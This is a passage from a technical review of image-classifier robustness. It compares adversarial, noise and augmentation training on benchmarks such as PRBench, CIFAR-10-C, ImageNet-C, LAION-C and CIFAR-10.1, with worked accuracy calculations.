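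By Goodfellow's break-even formula, whether PGD training beats ordinary training depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, PGD training loses 10.0 points of clean accuracy and gains 45.8 under attack, so it has higher overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of inputs are attacked. On SVHN, it loses only 3.3 points and gains 42.2, and the threshold is about 7%. DALE does much better than PGD training on SVHN, losing 0.6 points and gaining 49.3, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. If that result held up under stronger attacks, there would be little reason to leave an SVHN classifier undefended.

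The same formula works for noise if p stands for the share of noisy images. On CIFAR-10, CVaR training is more accurate overall than ordinary training once about 19% of images are noisy. PGD training is less accurate than ordinary training at this noise level whatever the share of noisy images, because its accuracy on noisy images is 84.15%, compared with 91.31% for ordinary training. On SVHN, CVaR training is better than ordinary training in every column, so there is no tradeoff between them. For someone who expects small random noise and no attackers, these results give no reason to choose adversarial training.

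### A larger comparison

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on a much larger scale, comparing 13 training methods. It covered 229 trained networks of ten designs on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its AutoAttack results show how misleading PGD can be as the only test. Under ten steps of PGD, the CVaR network for CIFAR-10 was 41.79% accurate and appeared nearly as robust as an adversarially trained one. Its accuracy fell to 33.45% under twenty steps and to 0% under AutoAttack.

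This network also differs a lot from the one Robey and colleagues trained by the same method, which had 0.71% accuracy under PGD and about four points higher clean accuracy. A different choice of ρ might explain both gaps, but they show that "CVaR training" doesn't refer to one well-defined result.

AutoAttack also lowered the scores of adversarially trained networks, though by much less. With PGD training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.86% under ten-step PGD and 46.34% under AutoAttack. On SVHN it was 51.39% and 42.13%. With the AutoAttack figures, the break-even thresholds for ResNet-18 are about 19% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on SVHN. The SVHN threshold is higher than the earlier 7% mostly because PGD training lowered clean accuracy more this time, by 6.0 points instead of 3.3.

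A better method or a larger network can lower the threshold again. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong. With MART and a wider network, Zhang and colleagues lost only 2.0 points of clean accuracy on SVHN, which puts the threshold at about 5%. Even on one dataset, then, the share of attackers that would justify a defence can vary by a factor of more than two.

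The main conclusion of PRBench is that adversarial training also makes networks resistant to random noise, while training for random noise does not make them resistant to attacks. The second claim is very well supported. With ResNet-18, the networks trained with uniform noise or CVaR had less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack on both datasets, while every adversarially trained network had more than 41%. This result agrees with the flat-boundary calculation of Gilmer, Ford and colleagues.

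Zhang and colleagues measured how often a prediction stayed correct under uniform random noise. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 8/255 (about 0.03), the rate was 99.63% after PGD training and 97.64% after ordinary training. At 0.12, about four times that level, it was 94.85% after PGD training and 47.07% after ordinary training. The researchers offered the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise, though they said they were not calling such methods obsolete.

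### Which images to count

These percentages leave out every image that the network misclassified before any noise was added. Zhang and colleagues did this on purpose, and criticised Robey and colleagues' evaluation code for including such images. In their view, a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise isn't robust in any useful sense.

The formula that Robey and colleagues published compares each prediction with the correct label, so an image that the network always gets wrong counts as a failure. Their results fit this reading, since no network in their tables scores higher on robustness to random changes than on clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite another paper that says a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero, which is how the formula treats it. Leaving such images out instead favours networks with low clean accuracy.

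The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 16% of the clean test images, and the ordinary network about 5%. The noise test excludes images that a network misclassifies when clean, so it excluded about three times as many for the adversarially trained network, presumably including many of the hardest. Worst-case accuracy in PRBench, however, counts all test images.

Multiplying each noise score by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both before and after noise. The noise columns below show this share, which PRBench does not report. They leave out images that a network gets wrong when clean and right when noisy. Including those images would raise the figures slightly.

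| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.08 | Noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 96.3% | 95.5% | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| SVHN | PGD | 90.2% | 89.9% | 89.4% | 88.1% |

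On CIFAR-10, ordinary training scores nine points higher than PGD training at the smallest noise level and 35 points lower at the largest. PGD training makes predictions much steadier under heavy noise, but Gaussian-noise training matches it at a noise level of 0.12 and is clearly better at the lower levels. On SVHN, ordinary training scores higher than PGD training at every noise level, and Gaussian-noise training is better than both.

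An adversarially trained network rarely changes a correct answer when random noise is added, but it has fewer correct answers to begin with. If random noise is the only concern, training on Gaussian noise is the better choice on both datasets. Noise training is also faster because it doesn't have to search for worst-case perturbations. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images took 3 seconds with uniform noise and 30 with PGD.

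The type of noise used in training also matters. On CIFAR-10, the same multiplication gives networks trained on uniform noise an accuracy of 66.4% at a noise level of 0.12, which is 13 points lower than for networks trained on Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise of the same nominal size does more damage to an ordinary network, so it probably makes training more demanding.

Other figures in PRBench support counting all images. Zhang and colleagues report how much better each network did on training images than on test images. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, the gap under the smallest noise is 11.4 points. Adding that to the test score of 99.63% would give an impossible training score of 111%, so they seem to have calculated the gaps over all images, including misclassified ones. The gap is 6.2 points for ordinary training and 4.8 for training on uniform noise, so the PGD-trained network's resistance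 to noise carries over less well to new images.

The two research groups also disagree about whether CVaR training is worth using. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, CVaR training raised the share of images classified correctly under 99% of changes by more than nine percentage points, while plain training on uniform noise made almost no difference. In PRBench, the same measure multiplied by clean accuracy was 85.2% on CIFAR-10 for ordinary training, 89.4% for uniform noise and 83.2% for CVaR. Robey and colleagues had presented their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it took 61 seconds per pass, twice as long as PGD. CVaR training is slow even without a search because it draws 20 copies of every image several times per update.

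### Larger networks

Zhang and colleagues also trained several vision transformers on CIFAR-10. These networks divide an image into patches and learn which patches to compare. The largest, ViT-Large, had learned from other images before its CIFAR-10 training. It has 307 million weights, compared with under 12 million for ResNet-18.

With ordinary training, ViT-Large reached 98.5% clean accuracy. Under noise of 0.12, it labelled 86.7% of all test images correctly (again calculated by multiplying), compared with 44.6% for ResNet-18 and 85.6% for an adversarially trained ViT-Large. Under AutoAttack, however, the ordinarily trained ViT-Large had 0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained version had 43.1%.

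These results are some of the clearest evidence in PRBench about which kind of robustness to research first. Much of the resistance to random noise, but none of the resistance to attacks, came with a larger network and pretraining on other images. Researchers working on ordinary accuracy would want both of these changes anyway. Their work should therefore help with random noise, but resistance to attacks seems to need separate research.

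### Using attacks to prepare for random noise

Some newer methods try to get the benefits of both by searching for errors and choosing which to train on. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed AT-PR, which looks for the largest pocket of errors within the budget. As PRBench describes it, the method runs PGD from several random starting points to find a handful of adversarial examples, measures how far each one is from the nearest correctly classified image, and trains on the furthest one. A large pocket contains more of the random changes that cause errors, so removing it should improve accuracy under noise more than removing a small one.

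On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AT-PR had 86.4% clean accuracy, 2.5 points higher than PGD training, and 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.3 points lower. Multiplying as before gives AT-PR 86.1% accuracy under the smallest noise and 82.4% under the largest. It did better than PGD training at both levels, and better than Gaussian-noise training at the largest. But AT-PR took 160 seconds per pass, more than five times as long as PGD training.

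Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler change to PGD training, called KL-PGD, which worked about as well. It looks for the change to the image that most alters the network's own output, as TRADES does, and then trains on the altered image with its correct label. On CIFAR-10 it had 87.6% clean accuracy and 44.8% under AutoAttack, and took 27 seconds per pass. Its accuracy after multiplying was 87.2% under the smallest noise and 82.9% under the largest, slightly above AT-PR at both. This casts doubt on whether finding the largest pocket is what helps.

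On SVHN, KL-PGD was more accurate than PGD training both on clean images (91.9% versus 90.2%) and under AutoAttack (46.4% versus 42.1%). At least some of the clean accuracy that PGD training loses on SVHN is therefore avoidable, which fits the earlier evidence that training methods cause part of the loss.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on the probability that a prediction stays correct under Gaussian noise. They express it through the distance between two probability distributions, one for changes that stay close to the image and one for changes that fool the network. Training should push the two apart, so that fewer changes do both. When the terms are written out, most of them cancel and the bound becomes

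P(correct under noise) ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any error)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. When the network errs, some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, so the correct label's probability is at most one half and the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.05, for example, the prediction stays correct on at least 92.8% of random changes. If the average loss is above 0.69, this version of the bound gives no guarantee.

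Improving the bound therefore means lowering the average loss under noise, which plain training on Gaussian noise also does. The method is new in how it chooses its examples. It draws altered images by combining gradient steps with random ones, favouring images with a high loss. It then gives each image a weight proportional to exp(−cL), where c is a constant and L is the image's loss, so that images with the highest losses count for less. With c = 1 and three altered images whose losses are 1, 2 and 4, the weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%. Standard adversarial training would weight all three equally.

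With perfect sampling and unlimited examples, the weights would exactly cancel the preference for high losses, and the method would become plain noise training. With only a few examples per image, it stays closer to adversarial training, but with less emphasis on the highest-loss examples. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improved accuracy under random noise, and that adding the weights to PGD training also helped. The most useful comparison is with plain training on Gaussian noise, which has the same objective and doesn't need a search.

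## Experiments with corrupted, rotated and re-lit images

Poor focus, a frosted lens or a change in light can alter a photograph, as can small random noise. Many of these changes go far beyond the usual perturbation budget. Worst-case training may still help with them, but experiments since 2019 suggest that this depends on the kind of change and the budget used in training.

### How the corruption benchmarks work

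*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides programs that corrupt images in 15 ways. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and four are digital (changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of every test image. The ImageNet version is ImageNet-C and the CIFAR-10 version is CIFAR-10-C. The benchmark is meant to measure how well networks handle distortions that were not in their training data, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and supply four others for tuning.

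Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually report average accuracy. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images. Suppose a model's error rates at five severities of fog are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The model's corruption error for fog is 200/300, or 67%. But if the model's clean error rate is 10% and AlexNet's is 30%, fog raises both networks' error rates by the same amount, and the relative score is 100%.

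Real networks followed much the same pattern. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, so nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet came from better clean accuracy. Some larger networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. This suits researchers who put ordinary accuracy first, since they would want larger networks anyway.

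### Fine detail and broad shading

Early evidence on worst-case training was mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Engstrom and colleagues had already broken, still cut the rate of label flips by 41% on sequences of slightly altered pictures. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found no agreement in the literature on whether adversarial training helps with corruptions.

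In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues offered an explanation for the mixed results. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad shading, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. Photographs are strongest in the low frequencies, and fog and contrast changes mostly affect these. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes high frequencies.

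The proposal is that adversarial training and Gaussian-noise training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shading. The network then copes better with noise and blur but worse with anything that disturbs the shading. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results mostly fit this:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
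| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues report that adversarial training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but made the mCE 8% worse, with the ordinary network as the baseline. Both results are correct, because the mCE averages ratios of error rates and so gives heavy weight to new errors on easy corruptions. Under fog, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, while under shot noise it fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. Both measures are reasonable, so whether adversarial training appears to help with corruptions can depend on which one a paper reports.

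Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding single waves of equal strength to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, while the two noise-resistant networks did much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. The team also trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail. Its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 91.6% on pixelated images but fell from 82.3% to 69.2% under changed contrast. This second experiment is more convincing because it reproduces the trade-off without noise or attacks in training.

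The explanation works less well for low frequencies. When the team trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but needs broad shading, which contains most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats fog, haze and contrast as the harder cases.

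The frequencies an attack changes depend on the network it targets. PGD produces changes with a lot of fine detail against an ordinary network, but against an adversarially trained one its changes are concentrated in low frequencies, as the content of photographs is. Attacks are therefore not just another high-frequency corruption, and removing fine detail by JPEG compression is not a defence, because an attacker uses whichever frequencies still work.

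### A smaller perturbation budget

Most of these comparisons used networks trained for the worst-case benchmark. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) instead chose the perturbation budget to suit corruptions. With an 18-layer network, ordinary training gave about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training gave 73.8% at the usual budget of 8/255, but 82.7% at a budget of 1/255. Clean accuracy at the smaller budget was 93.3%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

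They attribute the difference to clean accuracy. A network that has lost many points on clean images starts from a lower level on corrupted ones, and at 8/255 that loss outweighs the added stability. (The network in Yin and colleagues' table gained a few points on average despite its low clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues put such differences down to network design and training settings.)

In another version, Kireev and colleagues limited the total length of the change to 0.1. Even this helped, which is surprising because typical corruptions are around ten times longer. To explain the result, they first point to a weakness of training on noise. Gaussian noise of size 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image almost always has a total length close to 0.05 × 55.4, or 2.8, so a network trained only on such images learns to handle that one strength. Its loss was higher on both cleaner and noisier images. Adversarial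 training has to cover everything up to the limit, and it did not show this problem.

Noise training has a simpler remedy, which is to leave half of each batch clean. Kireev and colleagues' main results include it:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel value | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
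| Adversarial, limit on total length | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized photographs, adversarial training gained less than one point even at the best budget, so the CIFAR-10 result may depend heavily on the images being small. The method in the noise row has an unfair advantage because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the test corruptions, though they report that choosing them on the spare corruptions led to the same results.

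### Training on more varied images

AugMix, the best single method in that table, applies several random chains of simple image operations to a training picture and mixes the results, without searching for harmful changes. Its consistency penalty trains the network to give similar outputs for the different versions. On CIFAR-10, AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 14 points, with almost no loss on clean ones.

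AutoAugment, another data augmentation method in Yin and colleagues' table, trains classifiers on altered copies of the images. Its designers tuned its mixture of operations only for accuracy on clean images. Even after Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, AutoAugment had the best average on that benchmark and also beat ordinary training on clean images. For these corruptions, work on ordinary accuracy helped more than work on worst-case robustness.

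Augmentation might succeed only because its operations resemble the test corruptions. Yin and colleagues checked this by training on every available corruption except one and testing on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test, including contrast (90.2%, up from 82.3%). However, some of the 13 are very similar, so a network trained on speckle noise has already trained on images much like those with shot noise.

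Adversarial training and augmentation can also work together. Kireev and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that disturbs the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Adding it to AugMix with its penalty raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C. These gains are small compared with what augmentation had already achieved.

More recent work on CIFAR-10-C still looks for methods without an attack step. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) penalise a network when its output changes sharply in directions that make an image less typical of the training set. Combined with a plain penalty on sensitivity in every direction, this raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.4% to 82.9%, while the plain penalty alone reached 81.4%. These figures are below AugMix's from years earlier, although the networks differ. The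 paper's comparison also leaves out standard adversarial training.

Kozyra and Reinert also added their penalty to adversarial training and measured worst-case accuracy. Without data augmentation, the penalty raised accuracy by about six points on average over two strong attacks. In a test with TRADES and the usual random crops and flips, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. A method that helps with corruptions can evidently greatly reduce worst-case accuracy when the training setup changes slightly.

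### Distortions that are new to web-trained models

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar distortions because ImageNet contains few blurred or foggy pictures. Many current models, however, learn from billions of web images, which include plenty of both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images matching the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, one of these web collections. Each model they tested had an average accuracy near or above 60% on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, and scores had levelled off among the better models. High scores could therefore mean that the models generalise well or that they saw the test distortions in training.

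Their replacement uses six deliberately strange distortions. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other images, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The others shift horizontal strips and their colours, cover the object with geometric shapes, paste on stickers, or alter the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion is applied at five intensity levels to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, giving about 131,000 images in total.

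Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Models scored much lower than on ImageNet-C and differed far more from each other, but the best models matched or beat the best people. This is a large change from six years earlier, in 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich called image classifiers "decidedly subhuman" on corruptions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

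The low scores are weaker evidence of novelty than they seem, because the team set the top intensity so that either people or one standard model would be guessing. A separate comparison of image features is more persuasive, since LAION-C was considerably further from LAION than ImageNet-C was. Whether a model handles fog through generalisation or through practice hardly matters to someone building a car, but it does matter for predicting how the model will handle a distortion nobody thought to collect.

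### Rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting an image changes its pixel values greatly, but the change takes only three numbers to describe, one for the angle and two for the shift. With ten choices for each, there are only 1,000 variants, so an attacker can try them all. Logan Engstrom and colleagues did this kind of brute-force search in a 2017 paper and reported that a rotation and a translation are enough to fool image networks.

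With so few variants, random testing and worst-case testing give more similar results than they do for pixel changes. Suppose 5% of the allowed rotations and shifts fool a network on some image. One random try finds an error 5% of the time, ten random tries find at least one 40% of the time, and the full search always does. For pixel changes, the harmful share can be so small that no realistic number of random tries would find an error.

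Ordinary networks are still less reliable here than their clean accuracy suggests. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences in which a photograph gradually changes size, and an 18-layer network changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, even though the frames weren't chosen to cause errors. Training against small pixel changes doesn't seem to help, since *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* cites a 2019 finding that it doesn't make networks more robust to rotations and shifts. Training on rotations works better. In the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts even raised clean accuracy slightly.

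### Changing the brightness of the whole dataset

Ding, Lui and colleagues, in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the lighting in both the training and the test images, then trained new networks on each version. Their brightness remapping, a common way to adjust a photograph's exposure, replaces each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

x^γ

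A γ below 1 brightens the picture and a γ above 1 darkens it. Ordinary training reached almost the same clean accuracy on every version of CIFAR-10 with γ between 0.6 and 1.4, but under adversarial training, both clean and worst-case accuracy varied widely.

One likely reason is that the remapping stretches or shrinks the differences between pixels, while the attacker can still change each value by at most 8 levels out of 255. For example, two dark values of 0.05 and 0.10 are about 13 levels apart. With γ = 0.6, the gap grows to about 22 levels, and an attacker can't close it even by changing both values. With γ = 1.4, it shrinks to about 6 levels, and an attacker can close it by changing just one.

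A second experiment varied saturation, with higher levels pushing pixel values towards black or white. The worst-case accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% on the original CIFAR-10 to 79.7% on a strongly saturated version, while their clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. With saturation below the original level, worst-case accuracy dropped to 33.0%. This fits the result of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness is easier to learn when pixels are nearly black or white.

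These experiments show that worst-case accuracy at 8/255 depends partly on how the photographs were processed, so a benchmark score could overstate or understate a network's protection on pictures from another camera. They don't show that an already trained network fails when the lighting changes. On CIFAR-10-C, changing the brightness lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ordinary network by only 1.3 points.

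### Random snow and optimised snow

Comparisons between corruptions and attacks usually change both the kind of distortion and whether anyone searches for the worst case. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, separated the two by building random and optimised versions of the same distortions. Their snow program scatters flakes over a photograph. The random version sets each flake's brightness by chance, while in the optimised version the attacker runs PGD on the flakes' brightness and direction instead of on pixel values. Optimised snow in the right places did more harm than random snow, even though its flakes were often fainter.

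In a much larger later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published the figures for both. These are for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of about 76%:

| Distortion | Accuracy, random version | Accuracy, optimised version |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| JPEG compression | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Pixelation | 74.1% | 0.3% |
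| Elastic warping | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Shifted colour bands | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| Wood-grain pattern | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Striped (Gabor) noise | 47.7% | 0.9% |
| Coloured polygons | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The 2019 version stated that the random distortions "affect classifiers minimally". That is true of snow, JPEG compression and pixelation, but not of random polygons, which alone nearly destroyed this network's accuracy. In a separate study, people correctly labelled 91.2% of the optimised images, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones.

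Even with 1,000 tries per image, random search left average accuracy at 74.1% in one comparison, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%. A snowfall has many adjustable flakes, and their random effects probably cancel out, as random pixel changes do. An attacker who lacks the network's weights has an intermediate effect. Snow optimised against a small vision transformer cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 38.1%.

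### Predicting worst-case accuracy from average-case tests

Average-case tests are much cheaper to run, so it would be convenient if they ranked networks in the same order as attacks do. Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy, random distortions | Accuracy, optimised distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
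| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2% | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial, limit on total length | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel value | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Choosing by either average-case column would mean picking DeepAugment, another augmentation method, over the two networks that best withstand optimised distortions. The average-case and worst-case results agree somewhat better among networks without adversarial training, where all three augmentation methods beat ordinary training on every measure, though the worst-case gains are only a few points.

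Part of the disagreement comes from clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks classified only 56.1% and 54.5% of clean images correctly. Under random distortions they kept about 77% and 75% of that accuracy, slightly more than the 73% the ordinary network kept of its own. As in the noise experiments, they were fairly stable but started from a lower accuracy.

An average-case test can therefore show that a network is vulnerable to attack, but not that it is robust in the worst case. If random snow fools a classifier, an attacker can use that same snow. Even when random snow does no harm, as with ResNet-50, accuracy under optimised snow may be close to zero. The noise test that Gilmer, Ford and colleagues proposed for exposing weak defences has the same limit.

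General progress in image classifiers has nevertheless helped against optimised distortions. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a modern network without adversarial training, averaged 17.7% accuracy over the eight distortions, compared with 1.6% for ResNet-50, though it had 0% under small pixel attacks. DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled images, had the highest average at 27.7%, ahead of the adversarially trained networks. That figure may be too high because the distortion attacks use plain PGD. When the attacks made small pixel changes instead, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under plain PGD but 0% under the two stronger versions of PGD used in AutoAttack.

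The same study has some encouraging results for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 95.8% clean accuracy and 7.4% under optimised distortions. PixMix, an augmentation method, raised accuracy under these distortions to 15.0%. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised it to 37.3%, and the two together raised it to 45.1%, with higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone (91.4% versus 89.3%). The best balance came from adversarial training on 50 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which gave 51.2% under optimised distortions and 95.2% clean accuracy, less than one point below ordinary training.

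## Comparisons on newly collected test images

The corruption benchmarks reuse old test photographs, but a deployed classifier receives new ones. Researchers have therefore collected new images of the same classes and tested existing networks on them, first without attacks and later with attacks.

### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

CIFAR-10's makers chose its images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which other researchers had collected by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Many suitable images were left over, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues could repeat the selection in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search word and kept the 25 most common words for each class. The mix of words matters because a class's contents can differ from what its name suggests. For example, the most common word for "airplane"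 is "stealth bomber".

One researcher then acted as the original student labellers had, looking at the CIFAR-10 images for each word and picking similar unused images, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed unclear images. The team drew about 2,000 of the remaining images, keeping the same mix of words as CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the images until they had finished the set, known as CIFAR-10.1.

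In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet. They gathered Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who ticked every picture that showed a given class. The team hid some original ImageNet pictures in the grids so that it could choose 10,000 new photographs that workers ticked about as often as the old ones. This set is called ImageNetV2.

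Every network did worse on the new images. On ImageNet the drop was 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. These are three of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, trained with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| VGG, an older network design | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
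| Random features, a method from before deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |

No one had adversarially altered or degraded the new images, and the team had tried hard to make them similar to the old ones. In a small experiment, people were about equally accurate on the hardest images from the old and new CIFAR-10 sets.

### Why reuse of the old test sets is an unlikely cause

By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing designs by their scores on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The networks might simply have become fitted to those images. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost the least. The accuracies lie close to two straight lines:

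CIFAR-10.1 accuracy = 1.69 × CIFAR-10 accuracy − 72.7

ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 images came with about 1.7 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Chance can't explain the drops in accuracy on new images, since the sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Retuning the networks' training settings recovered only about 0.6 points.

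Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could have lowered every network's accuracy by the same number of points, which this comparison would not detect. But they found a more likely cause, the rule for selecting images, when they built two other versions of the ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original images when they required at least 70% of workers to have ticked each picture, and 2.1 points higher when they took the most-ticked pictures. Changing the selection rule could move accuracy by 14 points, although every picture had a correct label. But how often workers tick a picture can't be the whole explanation, because of the three versions, ImageNetV2 matches the original most closely on that measure and has the largest drop.

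They also concluded that more accurate networks are more robust, since those networks lose fewer percentage points of accuracy. That conclusion depends on measuring the change in points rather than as a relative increase in errors. As the table shows, the best network's errors nearly tripled, while the weakest method's errors less than doubled.

A simple model that the team proposed offers a third scale. It assigns each classifier a skill and each image a difficulty, and sets the probability of a correct answer to Φ(skill − difficulty). If the new images are all harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. For the three classifiers in the table, it falls by 0.45, 0.44 and 0.45. By this measure the best network is as fragile as the weakest method, and there is still no sign that years of tuning made things worse.

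### Effective robustness

If accuracy on old images predicts accuracy on new ones this well, a high score on the new images may only mean that a network was good to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy predicted by the line

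Suppose a network scores 95% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1. The line predicts 87.9%, so its effective robustness is zero. A robustness method then changes the scores to 90% and 82%. The line now predicts 79.4%, so effective robustness is 2.6 points. But accuracy on the new images has fallen by 5.9 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they count a method as useful only if it improves both effective and relative robustness.

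According to Recht and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues falls almost exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is about zero. Its relative robustness is clearly negative. With the published clean accuracies of 95.2% for ordinary training and 87.3% for adversarial training, the formula gives about 88% and 75% on CIFAR-10.1. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy by about eight points on the old images and, by this estimate, 13 points on the new ones.

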